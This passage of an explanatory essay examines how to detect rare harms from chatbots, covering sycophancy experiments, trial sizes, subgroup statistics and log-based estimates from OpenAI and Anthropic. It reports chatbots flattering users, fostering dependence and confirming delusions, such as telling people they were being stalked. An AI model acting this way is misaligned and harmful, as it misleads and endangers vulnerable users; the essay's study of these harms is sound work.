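The 23 percent figure depends only on the direction of two trends, so it would include somebody whose sadness rose by a point and whose liking fell by a point. It is therefore not the share of people whom the chatbot harmed. The trial measured sadness with a single survey question, asked four times, and losing access in the final week could push almost anyone's answers up. The number needed to harm is also only a net figure. The breakdown does establish that people in the same trial changed in different directions, which the averages alone could not have shown. It is unknown whether anyone in the last row later developed a serious dependence.

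Attrition was much less of a problem here. Of the 1,996 people who completed at least one session, 1,820 (91 percent) reached the end. The dropout rate did not differ between the assigned groups, so relationship-seeking chatbots did not drive large numbers of people out of the study. Still, 176 people left, far more than the 0.2 people whom a one-in-10,000 harm would be expected to affect in a sample of this size. The assigned use was also light. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 1.7 to 3.3 hours over the month, which a heavy user could exceed in one evening.

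### Trials on beliefs and judgement

Many of the reported cases involve beliefs, and trials have found effects on beliefs in both directions. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a chatbot could weaken conspiracy beliefs on average by arguing against them with evidence, even among participants whose beliefs were deeply entrenched and important to their identities. But that chatbot was instructed to argue, whereas the chatbots in the reported delusional spirals mostly agreed with the user.

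A later study, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), directly tested the effects of chatbots agreeing with users. It included three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy after talking to the sycophantic chatbot. Attitudes changed mainly because of the one-sided selection of facts, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. The study had not yet passed peer review when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

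In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal conflicts. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or proposed actions 49 percent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read either a sycophantic or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat.

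| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from AI or a person | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real dispute | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare the sycophantic reply with the non-sycophantic one. The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people knew far more about the situation than the chatbot did, although the experiments differed in other ways too. Still, a 10 percent drop in willingness to apologise is a large effect for one conversation. The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

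The critical chatbot may have caused part of the difference in these comparisons. If one chatbot makes people more certain and another makes them less certain, the gap between them does not show how certain people would have been without either. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, raise this objection to the work of Cheng and colleagues. They also point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, which were not instructed to be sycophantic or disagreeable.

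In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, about 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to support a policy. They first stated which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions.

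The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version increased the imbalance in arguments to 59 points and mostly removed this narrowing, but it did not leave people significantly more polarised than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result for the ordinary chatbot, and 82 percent said it would increase polarisation.

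Their explanation is that even a flattering chatbot usually supplies some information the user had overlooked, and that this outweighs the flattery. An investor who has forgotten about fees, for example, can learn something from one paragraph. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot were more accurate. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbots push most people towards extremes in everyday decisions. It applies less easily to conversations that go on for months, or to delusions, which by definition resist evidence. A man who believes he has uncovered a threat to national security may treat every new fact as confirmation.

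The two sides also disagree about whether people want flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic model, as did Rathje and colleagues, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the extra sycophancy made people enjoy the chatbot less. These findings are compatible if people like some agreement but dislike too much of it. Cheng's participants compared agreement with criticism, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Commercial pressure might then keep sycophancy near its current level without driving it much higher. For a rare harm, however, it matters whether a few people want much more agreement than the average user does, and an average preference cannot show that.

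Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether frequent users were more susceptible, and found that people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leaning more than others did. This is reassuring about frequent users in general, but the category would include all 1.2 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users, and people who spend hours a day with a chatbot would be a tiny part of it.

The main results of all these belief experiments are averages. Cheng and colleagues also compared people by recorded traits and found that sycophancy had a stronger effect on those with positive attitudes to AI and those who saw the adviser as objective. This comparison shows which kinds of people tend to be affected more, but not whether a few were affected very strongly.

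Even short experiments lose enough participants to matter when the effects of interest are rare. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule and received feedback that either confirmed or challenged their guesses. Of the 557 people recruited, 45 (8 percent) did not give the final rating needed to measure their change in confidence. That loss is not unusual for an online study, but it is 800 times as large as a group of one in 10,000 participants.

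### The rule of three

Even if researchers check carefully for a severe harm during a trial and find no cases, the true rate could still be above zero, because the trial may have been too small to include anyone affected. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate.

If each person has a chance p of being harmed, independently of the others, the probability that n people all escape harm is

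probability of no cases = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent. A higher rate would produce a trial with no cases less than one time in 20. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, np must be about 3, which gives

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

The table applies the rule to several sample sizes, generously assuming that researchers looked for the harm and found none. The last column multiplies the resulting rate by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

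| Sample | People | Upper limit | Users harmed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the nine groups in Fang and colleagues | 109 | 1 in 36 | 33 million |
| All completers in Fang and colleagues | 981 | 1 in 327 | 3.7 million |
| All completers in Kirk and colleagues | 1,820 | 1 in 607 | 2 million |
| A trial ten times the size of the largest here, or more | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 |
| A trial large enough for a harm ten times rarer | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |

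Even if none of its 981 participants had been harmed, the MIT and OpenAI trial could not have ruled out a harm that affects 0.3 percent of users. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a trial of this size would have a more than 90 percent chance of including no cases.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, and people used it only for technical problems. With 1,996 people treated, the rule of three would put the rate of harm at no more than one in 665. But that limit covers only harms that people recognise and report within the month. Someone who is happy about a delusion, such as the belief that he has a special mission, has no reason to press the button. Similarly, the four main outcomes in the American trial would have recorded a delusion only if it also changed how lonely, sociable or dependent the person was.

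The limit also covers only people who used the product as the trial required and whom researchers followed to the end. It does not cover the 1,558 people missing from the American results or people who talk to a chatbot for five hours a day, because the effective sample size for those groups is close to zero.

The rule of three also assumes a harm that never happens without chatbot use, whereas some people develop delusions anyway. If 2 in 1,000 people develop one each year without a chatbot, a year-long trial with 30,000 people in each arm would see about 60 cases among the non-users. A chatbot that added one case per 10,000 users would raise the number in the other arm to 63. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the arms by about 11 cases, so the trial could not reliably detect the three extra. By the usual formula, detecting them with 80 percent power would take about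 3.2 million people per arm. Fang and colleagues paid participants $100 each for completing their study. Paying everyone in the larger trial the same amount for a full year of participation would cost $640 million, before any other expenses.

### The ethics of exposing vulnerable people

Researchers could make a trial much more efficient by recruiting people at high risk. If a harm affects one in 10,000 users overall but one in 100 people with a history of psychosis, a trial of a few thousand such people might find it. But the researchers would be deliberately giving vulnerable people something suspected of making them ill, and an ethics committee would be right to refuse if the only purpose were to see how many got worse.

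Both four-week trials enrolled only adults, although some of the most serious allegations concern teenagers. Fang and colleagues provided mental health resources in the consent form and at the end of each survey, and Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare and held weekly debriefs. These protections are necessary, but they reduce the chance of observing serious harm in a trial. A participant who gets help after the first signs of trouble may never come to serious harm, whereas an ordinary user in the same state might keep talking to the chatbot without getting help.

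Companies could recruit enough participants by experimenting on their own users, as they already do when they test new versions of a product. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on emotional well-being and choose to take part, especially when researchers are looking for psychological harm. Requiring consent makes the sample smaller and less representative, since someone who suspects that a chatbot is hiding something from them may not volunteer for a study run by its maker.

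A trial of something that might protect people is easier to justify. Researchers could randomly assign consenting heavy users to the existing chatbot or to one that is less sycophantic or encourages breaks, and compare the number of crises in each group. Nobody would receive a more dangerous product than the one they already use. If the safer version led to fewer crises, that would be evidence that the existing chatbot's behaviour had contributed to some crises. The trial would still need enough people for crises to occur, and a plan to step in when they did.

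## Statistical methods for finding harmed subgroups

A trial or product test can detect a harm only if it includes some people who were harmed. Beyond that, the sample size needed depends heavily on the method. Suppose a harm lowers the well-being of one user in 1,000 by three standard deviations. Detecting it by comparing means takes 1.75 million people per arm, while counting very low scores takes about 101,000. If researchers already know which 1 percent of users are at risk, 245 people per arm from that group can be enough.

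### Counting people beyond a threshold

Instead of averaging everybody's scores, researchers can choose a severe score in advance and count the people in each arm who fall below it. On the earlier 100-point well-being scale, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 25 is three standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.135 percent of people without the chatbot score below 25. In the chatbot arm, one person in 1,000 has lost 45 points, and about half of those people end up below 25. The rate in that arm is therefore

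0.999 × 0.135% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 0.185%

For two rates, p₀ without the chatbot and p₁ with it, the usual approximation is

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives about 101,000 people per arm. About 136 people in the arm without the chatbot and 187 in the arm with it would score below 25. Counting people who score below 25 requires a far smaller sample than comparing mean scores, because the count ignores ordinary differences such as those between people who score 60 and 80.

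| Threshold | Rate without the chatbot | Rate with it | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (2 standard deviations below the mean) | 2.275% | 2.357% | 530,000 |
| 25 (3 standard deviations) | 0.135% | 0.185% | 101,000 |
| 10 (4 standard deviations) | 0.003% | 0.019% | 69,000 |

At a threshold of 40, ordinary unhappiness produces so many low scores that the extra ones are hard to see. A threshold of 10 looks best, but the trial would compare about 2 people with about 13, and the formula is unreliable for such small counts. Researchers also have to fix the threshold before seeing the results. If they try several and report the one with the largest difference, they will sometimes report a chance difference as a harm.

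The required sample size depends heavily on how common very low scores are without the chatbot. If 1 percent of people scored below 25 without it, and the chatbot still pushed half of the harmed users below that score, the trial would need about 660,000 people per arm. Detecting a rarer harm, affecting one user in 10,000, would take about 8.7 million people per arm at the original bell-curve rates. That is a twentieth of what a comparison of means would need, but only a company testing a product on its own users could reach that many people.

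### Comparing quantiles

Researchers can also choose a share of people and compare the score below which that share of each group falls, called a quantile. In the same example, one person in 1,000 scores below 23.6 without the chatbot and below 21.4 with it. The median, which half the group falls below, changes by only 0.02 points. Comparing several quantiles shows where in the range of scores a change is concentrated, and researchers don't have to decide which score counts as severe.

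The lowest quantile fell by about two points, but the harmed users lost 45, and many of the people now at the bottom would not have been there without the chatbot. The fall in the quantile therefore does not mean that anyone lost two points. An example with four invented people shows how far a change in a quantile can differ from the effects on individuals.

| Person | Score without the chatbot | Score with it | Effect |
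|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Ben | 45 | 70 | +25 |
| Carla | 70 | 95 | +25 |
| Dev | 95 | 25 | −70 |

Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are 20, 45, 70 and 95 without the chatbot and 25, 45, 70 and 95 with it. The chatbot helped Ana by 25 points and severely harmed Dev, but a comparison of quantiles would suggest that it slightly helps the worst-off, because the lowest score rose by five points and the others did not change. The same problem arises at the top of a symptom scale, where a rise in the highest quantile does not measure the effect on the people who would have had the worst symptoms without the chatbot.

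Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, gives a more general example, in which outcomes with and without a treatment follow the same bell curve. If ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes that each person would have, then

average effect on the worst-affected tenth = −1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ) standard deviations

Suppose outcomes have the same normal distribution with and without an AI product. If the correlation between each person's outcomes with and without it is 1, the product affects nobody. If the correlation is 0.9, the worst-affected tenth lose about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and if it is 0, they lose about 2.5. A trial would produce the same data in all three cases. A quantile effect, which is the difference between the two distributions at a given percentile, equals the effect on the people at that percentile only if everyone keeps the same rank with and without the product.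 This is a strong assumption for a product that may help some lonely people and unsettle some who were doing well.

### What a good marker is worth

Thresholds and quantiles work without any information about who is vulnerable. Finding a harmed subgroup can be much easier with a marker, which is a characteristic, recorded before people start using the chatbot, that identifies those at higher risk.

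Imagine that a known 1 percent of users contains everyone whom the chatbot harms. One person in ten in this group is harmed, so the group's mean falls by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 standard deviations. The harm also spreads out the scores in the chatbot arm, which raises their variance (the square of the standard deviation) from 1 to 1.81. Allowing for this gives

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1.81) / 0.3² ≈ 245

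An ordinary comparison of means works again, because within this group the harm is no longer rare. Less accurate markers still help.

| People in the trial | Share of them who can be harmed | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1 in 1,000 | 1.75 million |
| A marked 10% that contains everyone at risk | 1 in 100 | 18,000 |
| A marked 1% that contains half of those at risk | 1 in 20 | 850 |
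| A marked 1% that contains everyone at risk | 1 in 10 | 245 |

Researchers would have to screen about 49,000 users to find 490 with the marker, and the ethical objection to deliberately exposing vulnerable people remains. They could avoid some of these problems by comparing users who have the marker within a large product test that a company is already running. Finding a marker that identifies vulnerable users this well is harder.

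### False and exaggerated subgroups

A researcher who has no marker for the harmed subgroup may divide the participants by age, sex, diagnosis, hours of use and so on until some group looks harmed. If the chatbot affects nobody and the researcher tests 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

The size of the apparent harm is misleading too. In a trial with 2,000 people per arm, divided into 20 equal subgroups of 100 per arm, chance alone would make the worst-looking subgroup appear to lose about a quarter of a standard deviation, or four points on the 100-point scale. If one subgroup really loses 0.1 standard deviations, its estimated loss must exceed 0.28 to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate of harm will be at least 2.8 times the true loss. The same exaggeration occurs whenever researchers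 select a result because it is striking, and a larger second study will usually find a smaller effect.

The crudest way to limit false positives when testing many subgroups is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the level for each subgroup falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, which nearly doubles the number of people needed in it. Researchers can also name a few subgroups before the trial starts. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) note in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* that medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require this. They reviewed 189 trials from leading economics journals and found that 40 percent reported at least one subgroup analysis.

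Naming the groups in advance prevents researchers from searching the data until some group appears harmed by chance, but they can then miss a harmed group that nobody expected. This is a serious drawback when studying a product as new as a chatbot. Several newer methods search for harmed groups without naming them in advance, then use separate data to check the results.

### Causal forests and grouped effects

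A causal forest is an algorithm that estimates how the effect of a treatment varies with people's recorded characteristics. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, build it from many "causal trees". The researcher supplies each participant's characteristics, assigned arm and outcome. For one tree, the algorithm draws a random part of the sample and divides it in two by some characteristic, such as age under or over 25, looking for a division that separates people with different effects. It then divides each half again, and continues until it reaches small groups called leaves. The estimate for everyone in a leaf is

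effect in a leaf = average outcome of those with the chatbot − average outcome of those without it

The forest repeats this with many random subsets of the sample and averages the trees' estimates for each kind of person. This gives a predicted effect for, say, a 19-year-old man who lives alone and already uses chatbots daily.

A tree that divides people where the effects look different will exaggerate those differences, for the reason just described. Wager and Athey therefore use "honest" trees, which form the leaves with one set of people and estimate the effects with another. This leaves fewer people for each task. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) does not use honest trees in its main simulations, partly because they require large samples and partly because forests without them had done better in an earlier simulation of a randomised trial. That may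 be reasonable for predicting typical effects, but for an alarming claim about a small harmed group, the protection against exaggeration seems worth the smaller samples.

Separate data also let researchers test the predicted effects for groups, though not for individuals. Chernozhukov and colleagues randomly split the participants into two samples of about equal size. They train an algorithm, which need not be a forest, on one (the auxiliary sample) and then leave it unchanged. In the other (the main sample), they sort people by predicted effect into groups such as fifths, and compare those with and without the treatment in each group. The average effects in these groups are called sorted group average treatment effects. The researchers can then describe the worst-hit fifth, for instance by its average age.

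*Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the fifth of the sample with the worst predicted results may not have the worst actual results, in which case the predictions have failed. A researcher could keep dividing the sample until a division supports what they already believed, so Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random divisions, report the median result and adjust the significance level. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proposes a way to combine the divisions so that the whole sample contributes to the final estimate.

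These methods suit moderately common harms. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is harmed, and that an algorithm ranks people so well that every harmed user lands in the bottom fifth. Only one person in 200 in that fifth would be harmed, and confirming the fall in that group's mean score would take about 356,000 people per arm in the main sample, plus a similar number to train the algorithm. Counting the people in that fifth who score below 25, instead of comparing means, would cut the main sample to about 33,000 per arm. But in a training sample of that size, only about 60 people given the chatbot would score below 25, and only about 16 of them because of the chatbot. An algorithm probably could not learn to recognise vulnerable people from so few cases.

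*Group Average Treatment Effects for Observational Studies* (2019) warns that the standard grouped method gives biased results when people choose their own exposure rather than being randomly assigned to it. People choose their own exposure in ordinary chatbot use, where reverse causation can make a group look harmed.

### A causal forest in a trial of voter persuasion

Researchers have already used causal forests in trials of AI. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which people talked to AI models instructed to support one of two candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants. When the models used the standard persuasion strategy, people who talked to one supporting Pierre Poilievre ended up 10 points closer to him, on a 100-point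 scale between the two candidates, than people who talked to one supporting Mark Carney. The average difference between the two American conditions was 2.9 points.

Lin and colleagues then trained causal forests to look for people who were easier or harder to persuade, and estimated the effects on people held out of training. The forest trained on the Canadian data used 19 characteristics, including age, income, belief in God, political views and use of AI. Trust in AI mattered most, and people who trusted it more were easier to persuade. In Poland, age mattered most, and older people were harder to persuade.

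The forest analyses in the election study are labelled exploratory and post hoc, and there are good reasons to be cautious. A characteristic counted as important if the forest used it to divide people more than it used the average characteristic. Some characteristics will nearly always pass that test, even if none has a real influence. The different results in Canada and Poland could reflect real differences between the countries or just noise. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on AI-personalised scenarios about policy risks, also treats its forest results as exploratory. In one comparison with 644 people, it reports no detectable link between attitudes to AI and the size of the effect, though the election study measured different attitudes and a different outcome.

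The forests in the voter study could not have found a very rare reaction. Only 766 Canadians were in the condition that the forest used, so if a reaction affects one person in 10,000, the chance that even one such person was included is about 7 percent. The published charts vary one characteristic at a time and hold the others at their median, so they would not show an extreme reaction in people with an unusual combination of traits. None of the 19 characteristics concerned mental health. Persuasion isn't itself a harm, but a similar analysis could look for people whom a chatbot makes much more certain of a false belief.

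Another result from the study shows how an analysis can find a harmed subgroup where none exists. Among Carney supporters who had said they were 100 percent likely to vote, stated likelihood fell by an average of 1.23 points after a conversation with the pro-Carney model. The p-value was 0.023, so chance alone would produce a change this large only about 2 percent of the time. This result could be misread as evidence that the model discourages a candidate's most committed supporters.

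However, Lin and colleagues also report q-values, which take account of the number of tests. If researchers accept every result with a q-value of up to 0.05, the usual standard, they should expect roughly 5 percent of those results to be false alarms. The q-value here was 0.121, which is too high by that standard. Random changes in people's answers could also explain the fall in the average, because people who start at 100 can only go down. Lin and colleagues give this explanation for a similar fall in Poland. Researchers who follow the happiest or healthiest chatbot users should expect the same pattern, and would need a comparison group to distinguish it from harm.

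### The average effect on the worst-affected share

Ideally, a company would rank its users by how a change affected each of them, and average the effects among the worst-affected tenth. Kallus calls this the conditional value at risk of the effect, a term from finance. For a chosen share α,

conditional value at risk = average individual effect among the share α with the worst effects

For yes-or-no outcomes, the average effect on a given worst-affected fraction of people depends only on the share harmed and the average effect across everyone, as Kallus notes in *What's the Harm?*. If a chatbot gives 2 percent of people a bad outcome that they would otherwise have avoided, one in five of the worst-affected tenth is harmed, so the average effect on that tenth is −20 percentage points.

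Researchers cannot rank users by how a change affected each of them, but they can use recorded characteristics to find a minimum for the average harm to the worst-affected users. Suppose that a change lowers well-being by an average of 4 points among the tenth of users with a history of mental illness and raises it by an average of 1 point among everyone else. The overall average is +0.5 points. The worst-affected tenth of all users must lose at least 4 points on average, because the tenth with a history of mental illness loses that much. The worst-affected tenth may lose more, since some people with the history will have benefited and some without it will have been hurt.

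Kallus proposes a procedure that divides the data into several parts. For each part in turn, an algorithm learns to predict effects from the other parts, sets a cutoff for the share of people with the worst predicted effects, and then estimates the actual effect on the people below that cutoff in the part left out. In a large randomised trial, bad predictions only make the method understate the harm, because they select a less badly affected group. This helps a company avoid false alarms, but a reassuring result may just mean that the predictions were poor.

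In the French job-counselling data, the estimated average benefit of switching to public counselling was 1.22 percentage points. Kallus nevertheless found, with 90 percent confidence, that the average effect was negative in a group of about 56 percent of people, defined by their recorded characteristics. When he used only four characteristics (age, leaving school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region), he detected no significant risk, because those four were not enough to distinguish the harmed people from the others.

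Researchers studying chatbots face the same problem with unrecorded traits, such as a family history of psychosis or a recent bereavement. Kallus also derives limits on how bad the hidden effects could be, but they are very loose for rare harms. If effects on people with the same recorded characteristics average zero and have a standard deviation of one point on the 100-point scale, the worst-affected tenth could lose up to 3 points on average, and the worst-affected one in 1,000 could lose up to about 32. A trial that finds almost no variation in effects between people therefore can't rule out severe harm to a few of them.

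### LinkedIn's inequality index

At least one large company has checked its product tests for effects that averages hide. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn, the professional social network, applied a measure of income inequality to its users' activity. The measure is the Atkinson index. For activity x, such as the number of visits per user,

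Atkinson index = 1 − [average of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / average of x

where ε, which cannot be 1 in this version of the formula, sets how strongly the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is zero if all users are equally active, and rises as activity becomes more concentrated.

A feature might double the total daily visits of ten people who each visited once a day. If everyone now visits twice a day, the Atkinson index of inequality stays at zero. If four people average 4.4 visits and six average 0.4, the mean is also 2, but the index rises to 0.26 when its inequality-aversion parameter, ε, is 0.5. A decision-maker with that value of ε would give up 26 percent of all visits to have the rest spread equally. LinkedIn's researchers find a suitable ε by asking people how many visits they would give up for a more equal split.

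LinkedIn calculates the inequality index for both versions in each test and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Every month, a team picks the tests with the largest effects on inequality and meets the people who ran them. When inequality has risen, the team usually recommends examining which users gained and lost. Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that changes with no average effect often affected some users, and that the designers often hadn't intended this. LinkedIn cancelled one attempt to promote a feature because it increased inequality, even though it had no negative effect on the rest of the site on average.

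A chatbot company could copy the monthly review fairly easily, but the index is less suitable for severe, rare harms. If everyone starts with a well-being score of 70 and one user in 1,000 falls to 25, the index with ε = 0.5 rises by only about 0.00016, because it is built from averages. It also compares only the overall spread of scores, so it would miss people who swap places, as Ana and Dev partly did. The index might be more useful for hours of use. If an update left average use unchanged but led a few people to talk to the chatbot all night, a rise in the share of total use by the top 1 or 0.1 percent of users could reveal this change.

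### Higher criticism

Higher criticism is a test for a small excess of extreme results among a very large number of ordinary ones. It works even when no recorded trait explains the excess. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the idea to a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. In the story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5 percent level, and a senior colleague explains that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

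Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin do this at many significance levels and take the largest excess. For n independent tests, the excess at level t is

standardised excess = √n × (share of p-values below t − t) / √[t(1 − t)]

In a hypothetical example, a company calculates a p-value for each of 10,000 users. Each p-value is the probability that the user would get at least this much worse if the chatbot had no effect.

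| Significance level | Users expected by chance | Users found | Standardised excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 520 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 25 | 4.7 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 |

The higher criticism value is 4.7. Because it is the largest of many comparisons, it needs a higher threshold than a single test would. For very large samples, that threshold is about √(2 ln ln n), or 2.1 for 10,000 users, though a careful analyst would set it by simulating the whole procedure. A Bonferroni correction would detect an effect only if at least one user had a p-value below 0.000005, so it might find nothing.

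Donoho and Jin also work out when such a harm is detectable at all. They write the share harmed as n^(−β) and the size of the harm as √(2r ln n) standard deviations. In very large samples, detection is possible if r is greater than

β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾

(1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

With 100,000 users and a harm to one in 1,000, β is 0.6 and r must exceed 0.1, so the harm must exceed about 1.5 standard deviations. For a harm to one in 10,000, the limit is about 2.7 standard deviations. No method can detect harms below these limits, but higher criticism detects those above them without requiring an estimate of the harm's rarity or severity. Checking only the most extreme user works just as well for the rarest harms (β of ¾ or more), but less well when the harmed group is somewhat larger. These results are for samples that grow without limit, so they are rough guides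 for real data sets.

The method's main weakness is that researchers must know how often extreme results occur without any harm. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes that the early work assumed this knowledge, but researchers don't have it for a well-being survey or a count of late-night messages. If they assume a bell curve and real scores have more extreme values, the test will report harm in any large group, even one whose members have never used a chatbot.

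A comparison group is the natural solution. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) describes a version that compares, at every possible score, the share of each group beyond it, then takes the largest standardised difference. This applies the threshold count from the start of this section at every threshold, with an allowance for searching across them. Estimating the normal pattern from data makes detection harder. In a related setting with two noisy samples, *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (2020) finds that the limit on r doubles. The users' results must also be independent, but a frightening news event or an outage could worsen thousands of scores together.

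Higher criticism can sometimes establish that some users are being harmed even when no method can reliably tell which ones. That finding doesn't help a company contact the people at risk. It could still be enough to justify withdrawing an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because a company can restore the previous model for everyone without knowing who was harmed.

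## Estimating the share of affected users from conversation logs

A company that runs a chatbot can search its users' conversations for rare cases without recruiting anyone for a study. People can't read hundreds of millions of conversations a week, so companies use classifiers to screen most of them. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, so an estimate of how many users are affected depends mostly on how precisely the company knows its classifier's error rate.

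### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of trouble.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* turned the shares into head counts of 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with suicidal intent and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond with ChatGPT. Adding these numbers together would double-count users who show more than one kind of sign. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without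 a plan.

OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the figures may change materially as its definitions, methods and user population change. It also warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the result. Its post gives no margin of error for the estimates and no sensitivity or specificity for the system used to produce them, so outsiders can't work out how large that effect might be.

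The post reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to serious mental health situations and agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If experts call half of all responses desirable, two of them judging at random would agree 50 percent of the time, and if they call 80 percent desirable, they would agree 68 percent of the time. The figure also covers only ChatGPT's responses, so it doesn't show how often clinicians would agree that a particular user has signs of psychosis, which the 0.07 percent depends on.

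Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months or a year. OpenAI has since published other numbers, but apparently no new estimate of how many users show these signs. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI said that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. This tests the model, so the result would be the same if the number of suicidal users had doubled. In its first report on teenagers, covered in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI says that less than 2 percent of them chat for more than three hours at a stretch. This is useful for understanding heavy use, but it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

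### A week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The figure of one conversation in 1,300 mentioned earlier comes from this study.

They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse off. It could distort the person's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. The analysis had four stages:

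1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight model, screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four risk factors: treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. If it found a moderate or severe potential for distortion, it looked for signs that the distortion had really happened.
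3. Opus then wrote structured summaries of what the user and the chatbot did in these conversations.
4. An algorithm grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with severe vulnerability every day.

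The 0.076 percent can include conversations with users who have no delusions, because a conversation qualifies as severe if the chatbot either confirms a delusional belief or provides fabricated information. Outright fabrication was uncommon among the moderate and severe cases, though. The chatbot mostly validated what users already believed, or gave overly precise answers about things it couldn't know, such as what somebody else was feeling. In one group of severe cases, it told people that family members or intelligence agencies were stalking them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

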